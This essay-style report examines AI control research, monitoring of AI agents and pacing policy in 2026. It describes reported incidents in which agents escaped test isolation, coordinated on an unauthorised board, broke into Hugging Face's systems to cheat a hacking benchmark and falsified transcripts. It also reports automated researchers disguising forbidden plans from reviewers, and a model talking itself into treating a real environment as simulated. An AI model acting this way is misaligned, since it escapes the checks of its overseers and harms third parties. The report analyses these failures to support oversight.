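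Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the public report, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had removed evidence and which findings depended on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

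METR takes no payment from the companies it studies, though it accepts free use of their models, and it did publish criticism. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also found that the public risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This makes it reasonable to believe that Anthropic is speeding up, though the factor of two deserves much less confidence.

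### What happens if both speed up

No comparable estimate exists for control research. Agents are certainly doing some safety work, which took about 12% of the compute in Anthropic's AI-driven R&D, twice its share of all R&D compute. But a share of compute does not measure how quickly the work produces results.

There is a good argument that AI should help control research more than capability research, but only on problems where results can be scored quickly. Much of control research needs skilled people more than chips, so cheap skilled labour should make a bigger difference there than in work that has to wait for large training runs. The August study supports this for failures with public tests. However, capability researchers also have plenty of problems that can be scored quickly. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run faster. In May 2025 Claude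 Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. AI therefore probably speeds up control research a great deal on the easier problems, which have quick scores, but speeds up work on the harder ones less than it speeds up capability research.

Speeding up system development and control research equally would not be enough. Suppose that, at the old pace, developers need 36 months to build a system that current methods cannot control, and control researchers need 48 months to develop methods that can. If both groups worked faster by the same factor, the system would still be built before the methods were ready.

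| Case | Dangerous system arrives | Control methods are ready | Gap | Capability progress during the gap, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | Month 36 | Month 48 | 12 months | 12 |
| Both kinds of research go twice as fast | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months | 12 |
| The same, but nobody can speed up 12 months of the control work | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 months | 24 |

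If capability research and control research both go twice as fast, the ratio between their times stays at three to four. The gap is fewer months, but capability advances just as far before control catches up. Work that AI does not speed up, including passing laws, training inspectors and finding out whether human reviewers stay attentive, now has 18 months instead of 36.

The third case is more realistic, because some control work takes a fixed amount of time. A year-long trial of a monitoring system takes a year no matter how good the researchers are. To finish by month 18, control researchers would then have to do the other 36 months of work in six months, or six times as fast. A developer that can only double the speed of this work has to raise the control share, slow capability research, or accept the gap.

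### Control research that makes models more useful

Control research also advances capability. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, showed that people could train a system by repeatedly choosing the better of two short clips of its behaviour. They used about 900 of these choices to train a simulated figure to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code. This was control research because they wanted a way to give machines aims that people can recognise but cannot write down.

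OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used similar training, and its success drew a lot of money into capability research. Christiano argued in 2023 that holding the method back would have been a mistake. He thought people would have underestimated the models for longer and then faced a more sudden change when they found out. That may be right, but it also means that a project's purpose is a poor guide to its effects.

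Funders can better judge a project by estimating how much time it saves in control work and how much sooner it brings the dangerous system. In the example without AI help, a project that saves four months of control work and brings the system one month closer reduces the gap from 12 months to nine. One that saves one month of control work and brings the system four months closer increases the gap to 15. Funders should also ask what would have happened without their funding. If a competitor was about to publish the same method, funding the project has little effect on either timeline.

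These estimates will be rough, but some choices are clearer than others. A test that detects deception probably speeds up capability research less than a training method that makes models more helpful. The August study is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues published the code for their automated researchers, and little in the basic loop of proposing a method, training a model and reading a score is specific to safety, so somebody could replace the safety tests with capability tests. Publishing the fixes and tests while keeping the search program private would have reduced this risk, but it would also have made the study harder to repeat.

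### Who checks the automated researchers

Control research done by models needs checking too, especially if the models might misbehave. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts by agents in the August study, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of the tests in their training data, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. No cheating attempt became a reported method. However, the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught, and the agents were not trying very hard to hide it.

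Claude Opus 4.8, the model that did the research, also did much of the checking. It approved each method's code before the agents could run it, and later confirmed the suspected cases of cheating. Because such a reviewer may share the researcher's blind spots, Chen and colleagues also kept the hidden test where the operating system prevented the agents from reading it, a safeguard that works whether or not the agents are honest.

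Scores also reduce how much people have to check. If a person needed two hours to check each method, checking all 1,601 would take about 80 working weeks. Checking only the best method for each of the ten failures would take 20 hours. But this reduction depends on a score that identifies the best methods. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated researchers are more dangerous on problems without such a score, because people with flawed judgement can miss errors.

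Human review already constrains ordinary engineering. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces code faster than people at the company can review it. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer check every proposed change. In a test on past changes, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the Claude website. That is useful, but it would have missed the rest, even though these were ordinary mistakes that nobody had tried to hide.

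Chen and colleagues suggest using automated researchers on this problem too. Tests already exist in which a reviewer has to find deliberate sabotage in research code, and agents could use these to look for better ways to catch it. The people running such a project would have to plant the sabotage themselves to know the right answers, but a capable model might sabotage code in ways they had not thought of.

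## Overseeing AI agents in daily operation

Code review is only one way a company can check its agents. An agent may also search files, run commands, query databases and contact other systems, often hundreds of times a day with nobody watching. To keep control, people need a way to detect a harmful action and correct it before the damage spreads.

### From an action to a correction

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a slow web page, and the agent decides to delete an old table from a database. The first check is the agent's permissions. If the company has given it access only to a test copy of the database, the command cannot touch customers' data. If the agent has wider access, an automatic monitor, often another AI model, examines the command before it runs and blocks or allows it. The system keeps a log either way.

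Later, a second monitor reviews the log of the whole session. It may find a pattern that no single command reveals, such as the agent collecting passwords from three other agents beforehand. It flags the session, further automated review ranks the flags, and the most serious cases go to a person. If that person decides something went wrong, the company stops the agent, restores the table and withdraws the access. The company may also have to correct the model, since every other agent built on it could do the same.

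Anthropic assesses its own monitoring system by coverage, latency and escalation rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Coverage is the share of agents' actions that the monitors examine. Latency is the time between an action and the monitor's verdict. The escalation rate is the share of cases that a monitor passes on for closer review. People may still be slow to correct a problem after a fast verdict, so their response time needs to be measured separately.

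Figures of this kind are scarce. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most existing data come from capability benchmarks, which may not show whether people can still oversee AI research as it speeds up.

### Anthropic's figures for August 2026

The roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform made more than a billion decisions in August, or about one every 80 seconds for each agent running. Mint reports that an online monitor screened every action before it took effect, usually within seconds, and blocked one decision in 47,000. For a billion decisions, that is about 686 blocked a day.

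The offline monitor, which checks the logs afterwards, flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week. These go to further automated review, and about 50 a week reach a person.

The table shows how many full-time reviewers each kind of case would require, assuming each reviewer can do 30 hours of careful reading a week.

| What people would review | Cases a week | Reviewers at 10 minutes a case | Reviewers at 30 minutes a case |
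|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that now reach a person | 50 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| Blocked decisions | about 4,800 | 27 | 80 |
| Flagged transcripts | about 100,000 | 556 | 1,667 |
| All decisions | about 226 million | 1.25 million | 3.8 million |

Anthropic could employ enough people to review every blocked decision, but reviewing every flagged transcript would take more than the 373 safety staff whom Glass.ai found at four leading developers combined. Automated review is therefore unavoidable, but the company could send more cases to people than it does now. Even at half an hour a case, ten times as many escalations would need only eight or nine reviewers.

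Whether that would be worthwhile depends on what the other 99,950 flagged transcripts contain. If reviewers read 500 of them at random and found no real problem, the statistical bound used earlier for weapons trials would give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.6% contained one. That would still allow for up to 600 real problems a week.

### Why a low block rate is not enough

A low block rate doesn't establish that AI agents are behaving safely, since a monitor that is switched off blocks nothing. Very different situations could produce a rate of one block in 47,000 decisions. The agents might have attempted 21,300 harmful actions, all of which the monitor blocked. They might have attempted 213,000, of which the monitor caught a tenth. Or they might have attempted none, and every block was a false alarm.

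To distinguish these cases, the company needs to know how often the monitor is right. Suppose testers add 1,000 harmful actions to those the monitor checks, and it blocks 900 of them. Reviewers then check a sample of its other blocks and find that half were justified. The monitor has therefore stopped about 10,600 harmful actions in the month and, at a 90% catch rate, missed about 1,200. This estimate could be wrong, because agents may do harmful things that the testers didn't think of.

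The rate also gives every decision equal weight, but one missed action could do more damage than thousands of others combined. A harmful plan may also consist of steps that each look harmless. Anthropic's offline monitor is partly meant to catch problems that develop gradually across several agents.

Coverage figures can also mislead because they apply only to the systems a company has counted. Anthropic's 100% figure is for one internal platform. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop its models from helping people make biological weapons did not run on chats with the company's contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in Anthropic's August risk report. Those filters guard against misuse by people, but a monitor for agents can also fail by not running on some of a company's systems.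 A company therefore needs a complete list of the places where its models run before calculating coverage.

### People who watch reliable machines

"Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how hard it is for people to supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people to do whatever they could not automate. This usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

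Bainbridge argued that automation makes it harder for operators to monitor a process and to take it over. Operators who rarely run the process by hand lose the skill to do so, yet they have to take over exactly when conditions are unusual. They also need to know what the process has been doing, which takes time to learn. Even motivated people struggle to watch a display closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. She concluded that the most reliable systems, which need people least often, may require the most spending on training.

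Alarms spare people from constantly watching a screen, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. People may also stop believing alarms. If one in 200 escalated cases is a real emergency, somebody who reviews 50 a week will see one about every four weeks, after dismissing nearly 200 others. Anthropic had a related problem with its training environments, the simulated workplaces where models practise tasks for rewards. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, so the flaws stayed in training for longer.

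People are probably getting less practice at supervising AI agents closely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew on millions of interactions, found that the company's coding agent was working for longer without a person stepping in.

Bainbridge wrote about operators who might have to act within seconds, so her argument applies more to an engineer woken by an alarm at night than to someone who can spend an hour reading yesterday's log. Practicing on simulated emergencies would help that engineer. For routine review, companies could borrow a method from airport security, where scanners sometimes show staff an image of a weapon that is not in the bag. Planting five cases among each week's 50 would cost very little, keep reviewers alert, and measure how many real ones they are likely to miss.

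### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. To measure the models' full ability, it ran them without some of the safeguards in customers' versions. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

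Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test included 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had solved, and that these made up 93% of the exercises agents discussed on the board. Many agents already had the answers. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scoring. The attack did not raise their scores.

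OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had several opportunities to intervene earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a file | Nothing yet |
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
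| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders investigated an outage that agents had caused | They repaired the affected service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board | Nothing until 19 July |
| 19 July | Another alert reported unusual activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

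OpenAI took 11 days to notice that agents were back on the internet, which was eight days after the first breach of Hugging Face. Counted from late May, the delay was about eight weeks. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found another version still in use.

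The main missing safeguard was a monitor for the models' written reasoning. OpenAI already used such monitors on most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not on these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what the agents had done. Wijk and colleagues did not check the estimate, since their inquiry did not cover OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes. An earlier alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June the staff on duty let the test continue.

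For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects the people on call to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They no longer need to prove danger first. Half an hour is still long given the agents' speed. Between 8 and 13 July, they exchanged more than 250 messages in an average half-hour. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger an automatic shutdown.

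The incident also raised doubts about logs, on which all later review depends. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, apparently to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two findings may concern different records. Either way, a company should keep its logs where agents cannot alter them.

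### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It found three cases in which Claude models had entered real computer systems during security tests. An outside organisation had set up the test environment and mistakenly left it connected to the internet, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no access.

A letter from the office of US Representative Casar says the earliest case occurred in April and went undetected for about three months. It adds that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have found the cases. This criticism is fair, because Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement.

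Anthropic had relied largely on the environment's configuration to contain the models. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for common problems but is likely to miss rare ones. If three transcripts contain a break-in and reviewers read a random 5% of all transcripts, they have about a 14% chance of seeing any of the three.

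Better containment would not have solved every problem. In one case Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that the environment was simulated. In a separate test, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, testers deliberately gave the same model internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions.

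### Known remedies and open problems

Ordinary security practice could have prevented some of these failures. Others came from behaviour that nobody yet knows how to train out of a model or reliably detect.

| Failure | Is there a known remedy? | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors did not run on the tests | Yes, extend them to all uses of the model | Compute and engineers |
| A test environment was open to the internet | Yes, check it before each run and add a second barrier | Engineers |
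| Staff saw warning signs but let tests continue | Yes, set rules for who must stop what, and when | Training and on-call staff |
| Tests contained exercises with no known solution | Partly, check that each can be solved and reward agents for stopping | Staff time and some research |
| Agents adopted the goals of other agents | No | Research |
| A model explained away signs that its surroundings were real | No | Research |
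| Audits before release missed the danger | No | Research |

OpenAI had tested its isolation system, but the agents found weaknesses that nobody had reported. Developers cannot remove every unknown software flaw in advance, though they can add further barriers. If three barriers each had an independent 10% chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a thousand. Real barriers are less independent, because the same agents can search all of them for weaknesses.

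Cheating during training is another mixed case. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's production models misbehaved less in the same simulations, which suggests that removing such environments helps. But by the spring of 2026, the company was creating environments faster than it could check them. When it froze all changes in April, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use.

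Anthropic later wrote that both monitoring and preventing this kind of cheating become harder as models advance, and called the field "unsettled science".

Known remedies can make tampering much rarer. In OpenAI's experiments after the incident, giving the model the instructions and software used in its commercial products cut its tendency to tamper with infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. If one agent in 20 would otherwise tamper, a 100-fold reduction would leave one in 2,000, or 15 in a fleet of 30,000. In July, one agent's message board drew in hundreds of others, so the risk does not necessarily fall in proportion to the number of agents that start the trouble.

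The two kinds of failure therefore need different budgets. A company can set a deadline for extending its monitors and estimate the cost fairly well. Much of this spending may appear in its accounts as security or operations, in which case the control share would not include it. Teaching models to distrust instructions from other agents is a research project that may fail, so funders would do better to support several approaches at once. More money for research would not have helped OpenAI in July if its existing monitors still did not run on the tests. But a company that spends only on monitors will depend on them more as its models get stronger.

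### Pauses, staff moves and what has resumed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment and put more compute into monitoring. In September it began publishing regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models, starting with six cases, as Soni reports.

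Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and the outside security tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. Earlier, in April, the company decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, its largest known transfer of staff. Some researchers also left model training temporarily to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

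The 150 engineers outnumber the 119 full-time safety staff whom Glass.ai found at Anthropic, so this was a substantial change of priority, but it was temporary. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer, before the company discovered the break-ins. If the engineers spent an average of three months on the effort, they did about as much work as 38 permanent staff would in a year. A short effort like this suits a list of known repairs better than monitoring or research, which need people every year.

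Pauses also shift fewer resources than they may appear to. If the paused training normally uses a fifth of a developer's R&D compute, stopping it for two weeks frees less than 1% of its annual total. The main benefit is time to repair the safeguards before training continues. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step but ad hoc, and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

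Much of the work resumed quickly. By 31 August Anthropic had restarted its security tests and most of its reinforcement learning, but some high-risk environments remained paused. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest planned run on 28 August.

The Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped again in late September, pausing training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites, and would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving a release costs a company sales and lets rivals catch up, so this is stronger evidence of changed priorities than a short training pause. But OpenAI itself decides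 when its safeguards are good enough, so outsiders can't easily judge whether a restart is justified.

The pauses at Anthropic do not seem to have reversed the acceleration that METR estimated that autumn, just after most of the paused work had resumed. But a delay of a few weeks would hardly show in a trend measured over a year, so it is impossible to tell from METR's estimate whether the pauses slowed anything at the time. Responding to METR's report in a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also promised the company's own analysis of the pace, as well as new steps to strengthen safety and security.

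## Rules and institutions that would shift the balance

The companies that paused training in 2026 decided for themselves when to stop, what to repair and when to resume. A binding rule would take some of those decisions away from them. How well it worked would depend largely on whether outsiders could tell if a developer was obeying it.

### Minimum shares of compute

The most direct rule would set the share of compute that goes to control research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the US government require developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. Safety research would then get at least 83% of R&D compute (25 of the 30 percentage points not used for customers), compared with the 6% that Anthropic reported for one week in July.

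The project would apply the full minimums around when AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Its members' median estimates for that date range from 2027 to 2030. Until then, it recommends a trial with a safety minimum of 5 to 20%.

To enforce a safety minimum, a regulator would normally have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is hard because a company knows far more about its own projects than any regulator does. The project would get around this by having developers publish the results of everything they ran on the safety compute, along with nearly all the code. If a company used this compute to look for a faster way to train models, it would pay for the whole search and its competitors would get the method for free. It therefore has little reason to try, and anyone reading the code might notice if it did.

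However, a company that has to publish its experiments will keep its best code and newest methods out of them, so the safety research may concern systems that nobody uses any more. The project would let developers withhold some details, such as a model's architecture, and let auditors with full access to the records approve other exceptions. It would start with a minimum of about 5%, which would be tolerable even if companies wasted all of it on capability research, and raise it once the arrangement produced useful safety work.

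A developer could evade the customer minimum by selling cheap computing to a friendly company, which would use it to generate training data and send the data back. The chips would count as serving customers while they improved the next model. The project would therefore have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

A rule that sets shares also limits only the proportion of compute used for capability research, so the amount can still grow. If a developer's compute tripled every year and a rule cut its capability research from 50% of compute to 5%, that research would regain its original amount of compute in about 25 months. The AI Futures Project sees a similar weakness. In its modelling, a constant share adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, although the time would be more useful later. It suggests that the government measure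 models' capabilities and adjust the minimum shares as those capabilities change.

The legal basis is uncertain too. The AI Futures Project says the US government could impose such rules with little setup. A commenter on its blog replied that agencies have only the powers Congress has given them, and that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation or caps on capability. If the commenter is right, a minimum share needs a new law, which may not pass by the date the project wants the rule to begin.

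### Logging, classifying and auditing compute

Whatever the legal basis, someone has to measure how a company divides its compute among different kinds of work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a method. A company would log every job it ran, including the chips used, the person or program that started it, and the model and data involved. It would convert the hours on different chips into one unit and use both AI and people to classify the jobs. It would then publish the share of compute used by each category, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify the figures.

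Dean and Larsen illustrate the format with invented figures. In one example, a developer uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 2% for customer requests that it later trains on. Other research gets 4%, or about 6% of the R&D total, which happens to match the share Anthropic reported for safety. In a second, where the developer is pacing, capability research falls to 20% and customers get 51%.

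The result depends heavily on what counts as a capability activity. Dean and Larsen count compute as capability compute if the work has any positive effect on capability, even if it also makes a model safer. This includes training stronger models, experimenting on algorithms, generating or filtering data, and running models to support any of these. Anthropic's own rule was looser. It counted a project as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, but a project that was nine parts safety and one part capability would count as safety work.

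They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and edge cases are common. They care more about preventing a company from making much progress on capability with compute it has labelled as something else. For that purpose, counting too much compute as capability work is safer than counting too little. But overcounting would hurt control research. Alignment training often makes models more useful, so under a 20% cap it would compete with the next large training run for the same allowance. A company might drop some of its most practical safety work first.

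The obvious way for a company to cheat is to label capability research as other work. To help catch this, each disclosure would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as non-capability work, with projects that used more compute more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute classed this way went to capability research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one disguised project. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45%, but at least one would almost certainly appear over a year of fortnightly disclosures. Someone would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

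A developer could also split a large job into small ones that each escape notice. Seferis and Fist study this tactic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* and propose a way for cloud providers to detect it. Work that a developer sends to outside computers is harder to catch, because it never enters the developer's log.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure would have strong reasons to defeat it. They argue that further auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if the company tried hard to cheat. If this means 6% of the company's total compute, the error is small compared with a cut from 66% to 20%, but larger than the entire 4% that their first example gives to non-capability research. Such audits could therefore confirm a large slowdown much more reliably than an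 increase in a developer's safety share from 4% to 8%.

The penalty for a false report also matters. Dean and Larsen would start by including the figures in the safety framework that California already makes developers publish, and later include them in financial disclosures, where a false statement can bring heavier liability. They expect a chief executive who might be liable for the numbers would have staff check them carefully. Chan and colleagues would have companies track other measures besides compute, including how much of their AI R&D spending goes to capital.

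### Gates before training and release

A gate requires a developer to show, usually with a safety case, that a system is acceptably safe before training, using or releasing it. The rule does not set a share of compute for control, but it can still raise spending on it.

Suppose a new model would earn $300 million a month, but the law forbids its release until outside assessors accept the safety case. Control research that wins their approval two months sooner is then worth $600 million to the owners. Without that rule, the same research might have earned them nothing. Developers would spend more on control research when their models were harder to control, or else wait to release them. The regulator does not need to know in advance what share of research should go to control, which is a considerable advantage because estimates of that share are very uncertain.

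The AI Futures Project regards a well-run version of this as the ideal. Several third-party assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk each company was creating, and the government would take a weighted average and set a ceiling. The project's example is a risk of about 1% a month from each of three companies to humanity's survival or control of its future, which adds up to a 42% chance of catastrophe over 18 months. If the ceiling slowed the companies so that the same progress took 30 months, the total would be 60%, so a monthly limit would have to fall as the period lengthened. The project notes that even this is lax compared with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

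A gate can also reward particular precautions that a compute share would not. If a company caught a model trying to shape its successor's aims, slowing down would help somewhat, but withdrawing the model would help more. A company that must satisfy assessors also has a reason to keep its models' written reasoning readable, even when a less readable design would be cheaper.

The gate's main weakness is that it relies on the assessors' judgement. Companies will press them to find the risk low, and a government could use a subjective test to punish a company it disliked. A test of near-term risk also gives developers little reason to fund research that might take years. And assessors can only judge the evidence that current methods produce. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and OpenAI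 released it after outside testers said they could not establish whether it was safe. Under a gate, this doubt would have counted against release, at least until somebody developed better tests. If nobody did, either the gate would become a ban or assessors would start to accept weak evidence.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, calls for legal authority to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, with penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue. The proposal covers only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days.

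Thresholds based on training compute are becoming less reliable. When officials drafted the EU's AI Act, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, used 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now get much of their models' improvement from later stages and from data that other models generate. A capable model might therefore fall below the threshold. Anthropic proposes reviewing the thresholds every year and eventually basing them on capability.

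Rules that apply only at release also don't cover models that a company uses only internally, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in OpenAI's own tests when they began the attack. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that they would also cover internal training and use, and would let the authorities block either if capability passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

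Amodei also suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try 14 days, and the AI Futures Project prefers about nine months. METR's November measurements reportedly showed the length of tasks that agents can finish doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the newest model could finish tasks about 1.1 times as long as research agents could under a 14-day wait, 1.8 times as long under a 90-day wait and 5.7 times as long under a nine-month wait. Anthropic's trial will therefore do more to test the procedure than to slow development. A waiting period is easier to verify than a safety case because checking it requires only a date and a record of which model did what, but a company can let the time pass without doing any control research.

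### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of these rules require outsiders to work inside the company. In September, Amodei proposed that each developer give a permanent team of outside evaluators access similar to its employees' access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that the evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trained them.

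Embedding evaluators in AI companies would give outsiders information they now get late or not at all. During the summer's incidents, warning signs sat in internal logs for weeks. An evaluator who could read those logs and report on them without permission might have raised the alarm in May. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI later announced terms for what thezvi calls at least some form of embedded evaluators in *AI #197*.

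Because they also have trade secrets to protect, the companies have not given evaluators the full employee access they promised, as thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. METR's autumn review of Anthropic had the same difficulty, and the company redacted it heavily before publication. According to Anthropic's statement in ETV Bharat, that review was a separate project from the embedded evaluators. An agreement that the company can narrow or end gives evaluators a reason to soften their criticism. A law that guaranteed their access and their right to publish safety findings would remove much of this pressure. Even then, evaluators could only report how a company divided its compute, and somebody else would have to make it change.

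### Government institutes

Government institutes depend less on a company's goodwill. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models from several developers, and in August it found Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Both institutes depend on politicians instead. In June the US government told the American institute to stop publishing its evaluations, according to thezvi's *AI #172*. Unpublished results may still inform officials, but customers, investors and other researchers cannot use them. In the autumn, thezvi reported in *AI #188* that the White House was cutting off the British institute. An institute abroad that relies on American companies for early access has little recourse if the US government objects.

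### What the law already requires

Existing laws mainly concern disclosure. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Outside audit required? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
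| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California's | Yes | Legislature passed it in May 2026 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general models | Evaluate models, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents | Not in the Act itself | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The audit distinguishes Illinois from the other two states, as thezvi notes in *AI #170*. Illinois laws passed in the spring normally take effect the following January, unless they set another date. The EU has separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but these do not begin until December 2027 and August 2028.

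None of these laws sets a minimum for safety research, and neither the states nor the EU requires a developer to reveal how it divides its compute. The laws may raise spending a little, since somebody has to run the evaluations and write the reports. The penalties are modest for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The federal penalties Anthropic has proposed would grow with revenue and repeated offences.

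Disclosure laws are also easy to satisfy on paper. Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and use another in practice, and thinks a reluctant developer could probably game any risk report requirement. Audits would help more with claims that an auditor can check, such as whether a monitor ran on every test, than with a company's judgement that a risk is low.

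Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one. Amodei wants any federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the rules. That liability would still give them some reason to spend more on control than the law requires.

### Pacing by agreement

Because legislation is slow, much of the effort in 2026 went into voluntary pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that taking an extra year or two to reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment. Besides embedded evaluators, he called for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and for their governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman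 of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* also lists Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis among the supporters.

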